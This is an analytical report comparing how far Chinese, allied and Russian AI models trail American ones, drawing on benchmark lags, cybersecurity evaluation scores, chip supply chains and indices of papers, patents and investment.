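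| Measure, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American result | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end coding votes, rating | 1679 | 1631 | China |
| AA-Briefcase, rating | 1543 | 1574 | United States |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (September list) | 157.3 | 162.5 | United States |
| ExploitBench, full exploits out of 41 | 0 | 20 | United States |
| Simulated attack, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | United States |

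The apparent size of the gap also depends on how a test awards credit. ExploitBench gives marks for partial progress, and K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 57% in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 a few weeks earlier. K3 therefore earned more than half as many marks as one of the strongest American models without completing a single task. K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times.

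Moonshot's own results generally put K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counted 35 benchmarks in Moonshot's list and found that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them. The list had no cybersecurity tests and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

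scaling01 also showed how far the choice of index changes the lag. On Artificial Analysis's main index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were 49 and 37 days old. That is a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On an unofficial calculation of K3's score on Epoch AI's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's September list gave K3 almost two points more than that calculation, but still placed it between the same two American models, so the estimated lag did not change.

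Raschka's figure of 95 days lies between the two. He matches K3 to GPT-5.5 and uses the date K3's weights became public, 11 days after its launch. Using the launch date would give 84 days. So K3 was five weeks, three months or five months behind, depending on the test.

The shortest estimate deserves the least weight as a measure of general capability. scaling01 notes that tests of agents and short programming problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's main index, and considers the index a better guide to everyday usefulness. The shortest estimate may well be more relevant for a company choosing a model to write ordinary code.

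### The lag in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has the most detailed record of any field, because governments worry about who can obtain cyber capabilities. The studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed models were American.

Closed models have been ahead of open-weight ones throughout AISI's testing, which began in 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

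The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The higher figure comes from longer simulated attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the longer tests less weight because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly.

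K3's scores in July 2026 suggest that the gap had stopped narrowing. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI had warned that its result did not show whether open models would make similar ones. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a lag of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index. That is near the top of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the difference is weak evidence that the gap had widened again.

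In September, Epoch AI found a similar lag in a task unrelated to security, with open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning from photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

### Autumn 2026: a quiet spell, then Kimi K3.1 Pro

American companies released a series of flagship models in September and early October. Chinese developers released only lighter, cheaper models in the same period, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary whose title asks whether K3.1 Pro had saved face after two silent months. American models took almost all of the top ten places on several rankings, and people in China began to ask whether Chinese models were finished.

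K3.1 Pro changed the picture on 23 October. It was K3 with further post-training, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, explained. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported its score on Artificial Analysis's main index as 55, two points above GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and three below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The distance between the best open-weight model and the best closed one fell from 12 points to three. (K3's score of 57 in July came from an earlier version of the index, so the two numbers can't be compared.)

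Passing Astra on that index is weak evidence of passing it on Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis gave Astra and Fable 5.1 the same score, but Bogaart and colleagues reported a 99% probability that Astra was more capable. If the indexes differ that much on two American models, K3.1 Pro could be level with Astra on one and well behind it on the other.

Fable 5.2 then came out on 9 November. On 3 December, Raschka found it leading the Progress Index with 368 points, while K3.1 Pro had 337. Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 93 days before that date, which put the lag at about three months. The lag had been 52 days when K3.1 Pro first became available through Moonshot's service, and 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grew because no other Chinese model had overtaken K3.1 Pro.

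On Epoch AI's index, the gap in November was almost 17 points, using K3's 157.3 as the best Chinese score. An American model first passed that score on 5 March, which would put China about eight months behind on the day Fable 5.2 was released. Eight months is an upper limit, because K3.1 Pro is almost certainly better than K3. If K3.1 Pro is as good as Fable 5.1, as it is on the Progress Index, China was little more than two months behind that day. The true lag is probably between these two estimates, since Chinese models have tended to do better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on Epoch AI's.

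China leads among open-weight models, which people can download. The best American open-weight model in December was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323 points on the Progress Index. Closed models had passed that score 177 days earlier. Raschka estimated a gap of about three months between the leading Chinese and American open-weight models.

### What unreleased models hide

All of these lags are based on release dates, but companies have stronger models that they have not yet released. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too low because leading closed developers may hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

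Mythos Preview shows how long the delay can be. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it by 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, who estimates that it would have scored about 161 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic launched it on 7 April through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after 24 February. The February version may not have been as good as the one Anthropic later described.

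Including such a model can change a comparison considerably. In CAISI's July results for ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the table, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview.

A delay on the American side is only half of the correction, because Chinese developers also finish models before they release them:

lag between unreleased models = lag between released models + American delay − Chinese delay

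Suppose the public lag is five months, American companies hold their models for three and a half months before release, and Chinese companies hold theirs for one. The lag between their internal models is then seven and a half months. If both sides wait equally long, the public lag equals the internal one. scaling01 thinks American developers wait longer, partly because they do more safety testing, which could add about a month.

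Outsiders know much less about the Chinese delay. Moonshot must have been working on K3.1 Pro during the quiet months before its release, when China appeared from the public record to have stalled. A stronger unreleased Chinese model may therefore exist now, but China would be ahead only if that model beat both Fable 5.2 and the unreleased American models.

### Who led when

The table combines these records. "Closed" means the study compared closed models, led by American ones, with open-weight models, led mostly by Chinese ones. A study that covers only one date has no share of time to count.

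| Measure | Period or date | Who led | Lag or gap | Share of time ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to December 2025 | United States | Seven months on average, from four to 14 | United States 100% |
| Same index, extended with later scores | January 2023 to December 2026 | United States | 4.4 to 5.3 months at K3's launch | United States 100% of scored models, at least 97% if K3.1 Pro had led since launch |
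| Arena votes, from Stanford's AI Index | Early 2025 to March 2026 | Each in turn, then the United States | 2.7% in March 2026 | Unknown without dates |
| Overall tests by CAISI | June 2026 | United States | Six months (GLM-5.2) | One date |
| Front-end coding votes | July 2026 | China | 48 rating points | One date |
| Cybersecurity tests by AISI | 2023 to mid-2026 | Closed | Six to ten months for most of 2025, then four to seven | Closed 100% |
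| Cybersecurity index of Epoch AI | October 2026 | Closed | Six to seven months | One date |
| Progress Index, from Raschka | 3 December 2026 | United States | 93 days (K3.1 Pro) | One date |
| Same index, open-weight models only | 3 December 2026 | China | About three months | One date |

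## How do allies, partners and Russia compare with the United States?

Outside the United States and China, only the United Kingdom has a model near the frontier, and only if Google DeepMind's Gemini models count as British. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in November 2026, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The highest-scoring model from any other country was France's Mistral Large 4, at 26.

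These scores come from version 5 of the index, on which most models score lower than before. K3.1 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by two points on the previous version, but Artificial Analysis put it 11 points behind on version 5. This supports the longer estimates of China's lag.

### A distant third

In the table, "no score" means that Artificial Analysis lists the model but gives no version 5 result for it.

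| Country | Best domestic model | Score | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Gemini 4 Carbon, if it counts as British | 59 | An American company owns its leading laboratory |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | Capital, and a European market split by national rules |
| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon 375B | 18 | Needs American permission to import advanced chips |
| South Korea | Motif 3 | No score (Solar Pro 4 has 14) | Too few chips, divided among several developers |
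| Canada | Command A+ | 6 | Little private investment, gaps in infrastructure |
| Japan | PLaMo | Not listed | Little private investment, small public computing clusters |
| India | Sarvam 105B | No score | Cloud capacity about 6% of the American level |
| Israel | Jamba 1.7 Large | No score | Small developers with little capital |
| Russia | GigaChat | Not listed | Sanctions on advanced chips |

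Among the countries with their own models, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates come closest to the two leaders. The French company Mistral was closer to the front in 2025. Its Medium 3 model, released that May, scored 134.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in Epoch AI's January 2026 data, level with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released six and a half months earlier. The margin of error was wide, and the lag could have been longer because another American model may have reached that level first.

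The lag of France's Mistral Large 4 behind US models can be estimated only roughly, by comparing it with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It scores three points more than the August 2026 update of V4 Pro, and both CAISI and Epoch AI matched the original V4 Pro to GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. If Mistral Large 4 is at least as good as GPT-5, France was no more than about 14 months behind in late October 2026. The model's performance is also uneven. Raschka breaks its score down into 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

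The case for ranking South Korea third in AI is that it has several good developers. Artificial Analysis called it a "solid third" in August 2026 (Kim, 2026, in *AAII*). On the version of its index then in use, Motif Technologies' Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's Solar Pro 4 42, SK Telecom's A.X K2 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 31. The American leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Stanford's AI Index also ranked South Korea third by number of notable models released in 2025, with five, behind the United States with 50 and China with 30. Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each (The Korea Times, 2026).

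A third-place rank doesn't show how far behind a country is. Upstage's Solar Pro 4 had two-thirds of the leader's score in August but only about a fifth on version 5. The drop came from changes in Artificial Analysis's tests and in which model led, not from Solar Pro 4 becoming worse. Motif 3 has no version 5 score, so it isn't clear whether France or South Korea now has the best model outside the two leading countries.

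South Korean developers can improve quickly. Solar Pro 4 scored 42 points, up from 14 for Solar Pro 3, which dated from April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026). On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 12% to 57%. But chips are scarce. The government had made companies compete for a limited supply, dropping some at each stage, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in August that this could not continue. According to Kim, South Korea's models have roughly 300 to 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, while frontier models from the largest American companies have several trillion.

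The Emirati model, K2 Horizon, comes from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. It is weak compared with frontier models but very fast, producing 681 tokens a second, compared with 83 for Gemini 4 Carbon. K2 Horizon and Command A+, from Canada's Cohere, are the two cheapest models on the index per task.

Many developers in these countries aren't trying to build the most capable model. Cohere sells systems that companies can run privately to keep sensitive data in-house, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Japan's Preferred Networks adapts PLaMo for finance, healthcare and manufacturing, and the Emirates' Falcon models are designed mainly for Arabic and small devices. A ranking by general capability is a poor measure of how well such products serve their buyers, but it does show that none of these countries could replace an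 American frontier model with one of its own.

Much of the gap with the United States is due to money. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note for the Federal Reserve, Haag (2025) put private AI investment from 2013 to 2024 at more than $470 billion in the United States. Over the same period the European Union attracted about $50 billion, the United Kingdom $28 billion, Canada $15 billion and Japan $6 billion. In a policy paper on Europe, Mistral AI asks for faster procedures for talent, capital and compliance, and for better-aligned markets within the EU.

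Public spending has not closed the gap in computing power either. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public system for AI research, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). That is about 6% of the 100,000 chips in a typical frontier cluster, although Japan also has private clusters.

General indices of national AI strength rank these countries too differently to establish their order. In Haag's comparison, India is fourth in the world on Stanford's measure of AI activity but 71st on the International Monetary Fund's measure of preparedness. The United Kingdom is third on the Stanford measure with 27 points, behind the United States with 70 and China with 40.

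Russia's position is the hardest to judge. The state-controlled bank Sber develops GigaChat, and the internet company Yandex has its own models, but neither company's models are among the more than 250 that Artificial Analysis compares. That list includes models with under a billion parameters, so small size can't explain their absence. Western testers may have little interest in Russian models, or little access to them. Even so, someone would probably have tested a Russian model close to the frontier, so Russia is likely to be far behind, though nobody can reliably say by how many months. CSET is mainly concerned that Russia will use AI for surveillance and control of information, neither of which requires a frontier model.

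### Whose model is Gemini?

DeepMind began in the United Kingdom in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, according to Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind*. The combined laboratory is based in London and has research centres in five other countries, including the United States. Alphabet, Google's American parent company, owns all of it.

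According to its 2024 accounts, the British company, DeepMind Technologies, develops AI for other companies in the group and relies on them for some of its specialist staff, so who does the work doesn't settle the question.

Epoch AI's tables differ on which country they credit for Gemini. In January 2026, Epoch AI listed Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and the United Kingdom. A later table lists only the United States, and a third lists the United Kingdom first. Stanford appears to credit Gemini to the United States, since it counted only one notable British model for 2025, when Google DeepMind released several versions of Gemini.

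Whether an ally has ever led depends on this choice. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 18 November 2025. In the later table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it after 23 days, on 11 December. In the January data, GPT-5.2 scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro, so the lead would have lasted 79 days, until new American models came out on 5 February 2026.

Gemini 2.5 Pro probably led for another 22 days, from 25 March 2025 until OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. Epoch AI says the previous leader, OpenAI's o1, held first place for a little over three months after its release in December 2024, which fits the March date. The two Gemini leads total 45 or 101 of the roughly 1,435 days since January 2023. Any shorter leads in 2024 would add to that.

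| How to assign a model to a country | Time with a British model ahead | Time with an American model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| By the owner's country | 0% | 100% |
| To both countries | About 3% or 7% | 100% |
| By the laboratory's headquarters | About 3% or 7% | About 97% or 93% |

Gemini led again in the autumn of 2026, this time on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5, and stayed first until Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. Google had at first opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, so it would not count as a public release under a strict definition.

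A laboratory's headquarters are a reasonable guide to where its expertise is, and by that rule Britain is the only ally with a frontier laboratory. Ownership is a better guide to control, because Alphabet decides who can use Gemini and which data centres run it. It therefore makes more sense to use the owner's country when judging whether the United States might fall behind another country. None of the three rules changes the comparison with China, because a lead credited to Britain would not count as a lead for China.

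Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded by former Google researchers, says its Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos. According to Axios, the product uses American laboratories' models as interchangeable parts. It would therefore lose much of its ability if those laboratories cut off access. In June 2026, officials told Axios that Chinese and Japanese models had approached the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). If the officials had Fugu Ultra in mind, Japan's own capability is well below what their warning suggests.

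A company can also build on a foreign model without any continuing tie to that model's developer. Spain's Multiverse Computing based its Quasar model on GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded, but Quasar isn't evidence that Spain could train a similar model from scratch.

### Where the United States depends on allies

The United States trails some allies on narrower measures. South Korea had 14.31 AI patents per 100,000 people in Stanford's latest count, and the United States had 4.68. In the official surveys that Haag collected, 19.8% of German firms used AI, compared with 12.2% in Canada and 9.4% in the United States. The surveys aren't fully comparable, because the American one covers the past two weeks and the European one covers the whole year.

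Dependence on other countries for chips matters more. American companies such as Nvidia design advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC usually makes them. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. Each processor is then packaged with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to avoid delaying the processor.

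ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Taiwan had about nine-tenths of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors around 2020, though TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung had about four-fifths of the high-bandwidth memory market in 2025, and the American company Micron had most of the rest.

An interruption would leave existing data centres running and would mainly slow the growth of new capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, growing about 2.2 times a year, or 48% in six months. If Taiwan's output stopped for six months and other producers provided a tenth of the usual supply, capacity would grow by only about 5%, leaving the world with 29% less computing power than it would otherwise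 have had.

The same calculation for South Korean memory, with a fifth of the supply continuing, gives a loss of 26%. Both calculations assume that there are no stockpiles, that other producers can't expand in time, and that the remaining suppliers sell to AI companies in the usual proportions. If Micron switched its ordinary memory production to AI, for example, the loss would be smaller.

A halt in Dutch deliveries would take longer to do damage, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. It would mainly limit new factories, although existing machines would also become less reliable over time without ASML's parts and engineers. Europe 2031 estimates that half of the world's EUV capacity could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI computing power between 2026 and 2031. Reaching the 373 gigawatts it forecasts by 2031 would use at least 87% of that, leaving little room for a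 shortage of machines unless chipmakers switch capacity from phones and other products to AI.

These foreign suppliers also depend on the United States. ASML needs American components, and TSMC and SK Hynix earn much of their income from American chip designers. Each would seriously harm itself by cutting off the United States, so accidents, wars and natural disasters are more plausible causes of a supply interruption than an embargo by an ally.

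### Pooling strengths or building alone

On one view, these dependencies are part of the American lead, because they lie in friendly countries and China lacks the same access. CSET argues that America's alliances are a comparative advantage that the United States could waste. The United States and its allies account for more than two-thirds of the world's research and development, and CSET wants them to share data sets, coordinate research funding and limit China's access to chipmaking equipment.

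Scott and Pan (2026) make a similar case in *Allies and partners*, a brief for the Atlantic Council's commission on AI. They argue for "allied AI stacks", sets of chips, data centres, models and software in which allies supply some of the parts. They say these would help most in chip manufacturing, high-bandwidth memory, open-source models and critical minerals, where the United States is weak.

Lithography is the best evidence for pooling American and allied strengths. China can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines because the Dutch government, at American urging, has never let ASML sell them to China. The United States could not have blocked these sales so easily alone, since no American company makes a complete EUV machine.

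Allies add less in money and models. In Haag's figures, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan together had about $99 billion of private AI investment, which would increase the American total by about a fifth. Mistral Large 4 scores well below the best American and Chinese models, so adding it to the American side doesn't raise that side's top score. It might help with open models, where the United States trails China. In August Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential adviser in Seoul, said that South Korea had overtaken the United States in open-weight models, but that was before Amazon released Ergo.

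The opposing view is that allies should build their own capacity because they can't be sure of keeping access to American models and chips. Scott and Pan, who favour pooling, acknowledge the fear that Washington could use a "kill switch", shutting off AI systems to force a diplomatic concession. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, argues that a country is completely protected only if it trains its own model and runs it on its own chips. It considers South Korea the clear leader in such "sovereign AI".

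Allies have already seen that access to the best models can depend on an American company's decision. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, and the general public waited 63 days for a model of similar strength. Safety was a plausible reason for the delay. This is evidence that restrictions happen, but not that the US government would cut off an ally in a dispute.

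Trust may also have declined. In a CSET survey published soon after the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, 80% of officials from more than a dozen allies and partners said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. Scott and Pan describe allies in 2026 as sceptical of American intentions, partly because of Washington's territorial disputes. They also report that governments from Brazil to Germany are considering rules that favour domestic suppliers. As of early 2026, however, Scott and Pan judged a real turn away from American companies "more a risk than a reality".

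A national model gives only partial independence. Mistral and Upstage still need chips that American companies design and Taiwan manufactures, so losing access to those chips would stop them from training successors. South Korea is better protected than most countries because it makes the memory that Nvidia needs and could threaten to withhold it. Europe has similar leverage through ASML. Europe 2031 adds that foreign governments would hesitate to restrict a continent that already owned a large share of the world's AI computing power, but it estimates Europe's share at only about 5%.

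Countries can also protect themselves more cheaply by downloading open-weight models. Epoch AI puts the average lag of such models at four months, which is probably much shorter than the lag of any ally's own models. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so a government that lost access to Claude or GPT could run Kimi on its own machines, and it is much stronger than Mistral Large 4. The government would then depend on a Chinese company for the next version, and would have to check the model for hidden faults or political bias. A country that trusts neither American nor Chinese suppliers may find a weaker domestic model worth the cost, especially for defence or government records.

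The two strategies compete most directly over scarce chips. Europe 2031 describes a path on which Europe triples its share of the world's AI computing power to 15% by 2031. Because the supply of chips is nearly fixed, most of the increase would come from the United States' share, which would fall by about nine percentage points, while China's would fall by about one and a half. European independence on that scale would shrink the American lead over China in computing power but slightly enlarge the combined lead of the United States and Europe.

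## In which fields does the United States lead, and in which does it trail?

The United States attracts far more private investment in AI than China and has slightly more of the most-cited papers, while China publishes more papers, wins more patents and installs more factory robots. How often the United States comes first depends heavily on how analysts count. An Australian study puts it first in five of 74 technologies, and a 2025 academic index puts it ahead of China in six of seven areas.

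To calculate the share of fields a country leads, an analyst has to pick an indicator for each field and count how often the country ranks first. The choice of indicator can affect the result as much as the facts do. A count of papers, for example, measures research but is a weak measure of products. Like a share of time, a share of fields ignores the size of each lead.

### The Critical Technology Tracker

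The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, covers 74 technologies in its Critical Technology Tracker, including AI, biotechnology, energy and defence. For each one, ASPI takes the most-cited 10% of research papers from the past five years and ranks countries by how many of those papers they produced.

China ranked first in 69 technologies for 2021 to 2025, up from 66 a year earlier, according to The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, published by ASPI in March 2026. The United States had led in the other eight that earlier year, Asia Times reported in December 2025, but it then lost three to China and now leads in five. Coughter's article for SSTI, an American innovation group, gives the totals for earlier periods.

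| Years of the papers | Technologies covered | United States first | American share of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 64 | 60 | 94% |
| 2019–2023 | 64 | 7 | 11% |
| 2020–2024 | 74 | 8 | 11% |
| 2021–2025 | 74 | 5 | 7% |

The United States lost its narrow lead in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, in ASPI's latest update. It was one of three technologies in which the leading country changed. In other AI fields, China is far ahead. ASPI gives a technology a high "monopoly risk" rating when the leading country publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as the runner-up and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. The number of AI technologies with that rating doubled to four in the update, which added machine learning and advanced data analytics. Computer vision and generative AI already had high ratings in 2025, according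 to Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner*.

The rating shows where the researchers are concentrated, which affects how hard it would be for another country to catch up. "Monopoly" is a strong word for this, since anyone can read a published paper and the rating doesn't show that China controls a market.

India is ahead of the United States in 16 of the 69 technologies that China leads, so the United States is third or lower in those. Among allies, the United Kingdom is in the top five in 40 technologies, down from 48, while South Korea has risen from 32 to 36. Japan is in the top five in only three, compared with ten a decade ago. The European Union would lead in three technologies if ASPI counted it as one country.

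### What papers miss

Generative AI is the clearest case of the United States trailing in research papers but leading in products. From 2020 to 2024, China published more than three times as much high-impact research on it as any other country. Yet American models held the top score on Epoch AI's index throughout 2023 and 2024, and the best Chinese model was at times more than a year behind.

Part of the explanation is that leading companies publish less of their best work, and a method that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps secret doesn't count towards the American total. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Companies produced 19 of them in 2022 but only six in 2024, although industry's share of notable new models kept growing.

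A five-year window is also slow to reflect changes in AI, where models are out of date within months. A paper just inside the top 10% counts as much as one that founds a new field, which favours a country with very many good researchers.

ASPI describes its tracker's paper count as a measure of research effort that points to a country's future level of technology, not its current one. That is plausible, because research trains people whom companies later hire, but the AI results so far give it only weak support. China's lead in papers may yet turn into a lead in models. But computing power and commercial secrets may matter more than published research, in which case China could lead in papers for years without leading in models.

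### Composite indices and their weights

A composite index combines many indicators into one score, so it can take the size of each lead into account. The analyst first puts every indicator on a common scale, usually from 0 to 100:

scaled score = 100 × (value − low) / (high − low)

The "low" value scores 0 and the "high" value scores 100. The analyst then multiplies each scaled score by a weight and adds the results.

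Neither step has a single correct answer. Suppose countries A and B have the following invented scores.

| | Models | Investment | Factory use | Total if the weights are 50%, 30%, 20% | Total if the weights are 30%, 20%, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 77 | 63 |
| Country B | 75 | 50 | 90 | 70.5 | 77.5 |

With the same scores, A wins by 6.5 points when models get the most weight, and B wins by 14.5 when factory use does. A simple count of fields, which ignores the weights, would put A ahead in two of three.

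Li and Yin (2025), in *Quantifying the AI Gap*, gave the United States 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4. They scored each country on seven dimensions, and each dimension's weight is the most points a country can get in it.

| Dimension | Most points possible | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 | 3.6 |
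| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 0.2 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 | −2.9 |

The American lead in this index is fairly robust to changes in the weights. China leads only in social impact, and the two countries would tie if that dimension's weight rose from 10% to about 31% and the other weights shrank in proportion.

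The contents of each dimension are easier to dispute. Policy and governance accounts for 3.6 points of the 8.7-point gap. Li and Yin attribute the high American score partly to rapid growth in federal and state action on AI legislation, but more legislation could help AI or hold it back. Removing the policy dimension and rescaling the rest to 100 would shrink the gap to 5.7 points. Li and Yin also cite factory robots as evidence of social impact, though another analyst might well put them under industry. Much of the data dates from 2023 and 2024, and Li and Yin acknowledge that the index doesn't fully capture the 2024 surge in general-purpose models.

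Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an established index, shows a much wider gap, 70 points to 40 in the edition that Haag used. The two indices use different indicators, and how an index scales its indicators can also greatly change the gap. Private investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. If the highest country gets 100 and zero investment gets 0, China scores 4. Li and Yin instead use fixed reference points, so a country's score doesn't depend on which other countries are in the sample. On a logarithmic scale from $1 billion to $300 billion, where each doubling earns the same number of points, China would score 44 and the United States 99.

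### Five subjects, counted two ways

The individual indicators leave just as much room for choice. The table compares the two countries on five subjects, first by total volume and then by a measure of influence or intensity. Most of the figures come from Stanford HAI. The robot totals come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, and the robot density figure comes from the trade publication I-Connect007. The shares of people using AI are Microsoft estimates for the first half of 2025, reported in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The numbers of users and the investment per person are rough calculations from population figures.

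| Subject | Total volume: United States | Total volume: China | Influence or intensity: United States | Influence or intensity: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | About $840 per person | About $9 per person |
| AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% of the world total | 17.8% | 46 of the 100 most cited | 41 |
| AI patents | 12.1% of those granted in 2024 | 74.2% | 51.9% of citations, 2010–2024 | 29.8% |
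| Industrial robots | 38,500 installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Eighth in robots per factory worker | Below the United States, at 166 per 10,000 |
| Public use of AI | About 57 million people | About 150 million | 26.3% of working-age people | 15.4% |

The United States leads in one of five subjects by volume and in all five by the other measures. Someone could therefore get the answer they wanted from accurate figures by choosing which measures to use. Even the lead in all five depends on a favourable choice of indicators, because China also leads in patents per person, with 7.0 per 100,000 people to America's 4.7.

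Volume is probably the better guide to a country's total economic or military strength, since a factory's output depends on how many robots it has rather than on the national average. Intensity better shows how far AI has changed the way a typical person or company works. Both measures matter, so the share of fields in which the United States leads or trails means little without the list of indicators used.

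### Private money and state money

The United States received 23 times as much private AI investment as China in 2025, and the gap is growing. American investment rose by 160% in a year, compared with 32% in China. A few very large deals account for much of this. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone was more than three times China's total for the year. Since 2013, the United States has received $757 billion and China $132 billion, a smaller ratio of 5.7 to 1.

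These figures leave out most of what the Chinese state spends. Chinese authorities set up "government guidance funds", which invest public money in companies to earn a return and serve the government's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including about $184 billion in AI firms. The amount invested in AI firms is more than all the private AI investment recorded in China since 2013.

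The American government also spends on AI, but far less, with about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Adding public money on both sides reduces the American advantage since 2013 to about 2.5 to 1. This ratio is rough because the Chinese estimate starts 13 years before the private figures and stops two years before they end, and deals that included both state and private investors may be counted twice.

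The estimate gives no yearly figures, so nobody can confidently make the same correction for 2025 alone. Spread evenly over 24 years, the funds' $184 billion would add about $8 billion a year, and the American lead in 2025 would still be about 14 to 1. The true annual amount could be much higher, since most AI companies are young. In March 2025 China also announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other advanced technologies. But the Chinese state would have had to supply more than $270 billion to match American private investment that year, so the United States still led, though by an uncertain margin.

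Private investment figures also exclude what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend from their own income, so they mainly show where investors back young companies. In 2025, the United States had 1,953 newly funded AI companies, the United Kingdom had 172 and China had 161.

### Papers and patents

China's lead in AI research shrinks as the measure becomes more selective. In 2024 it had 2.4 times the American share of all AI papers but only 1.6 times the American share of citations, and it had fewer papers than the United States among the 100 most cited. The American lead in the top 100 fell from 31 papers in 2021 to 24, then 16, and then five in 2024. The 2024 list may still change, because those papers have had less time to collect citations.

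The publication figures have large gaps. Stanford HAI counts only English-language papers, which probably understates China's output, and it could not identify the country for 39% of papers in 2024. A paper with authors in both the United States and China counts once for each country.

Patents show a similar split between quantity and influence. America's share of new AI patents fell from a peak of 43% in 2015 to 12% in 2024, yet its patents received more than half of all citations from later ones. Part of this contrast arises because the citation figures go back to 2010, when China's share of patents was much lower, and older patents have had longer to attract citations. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country.

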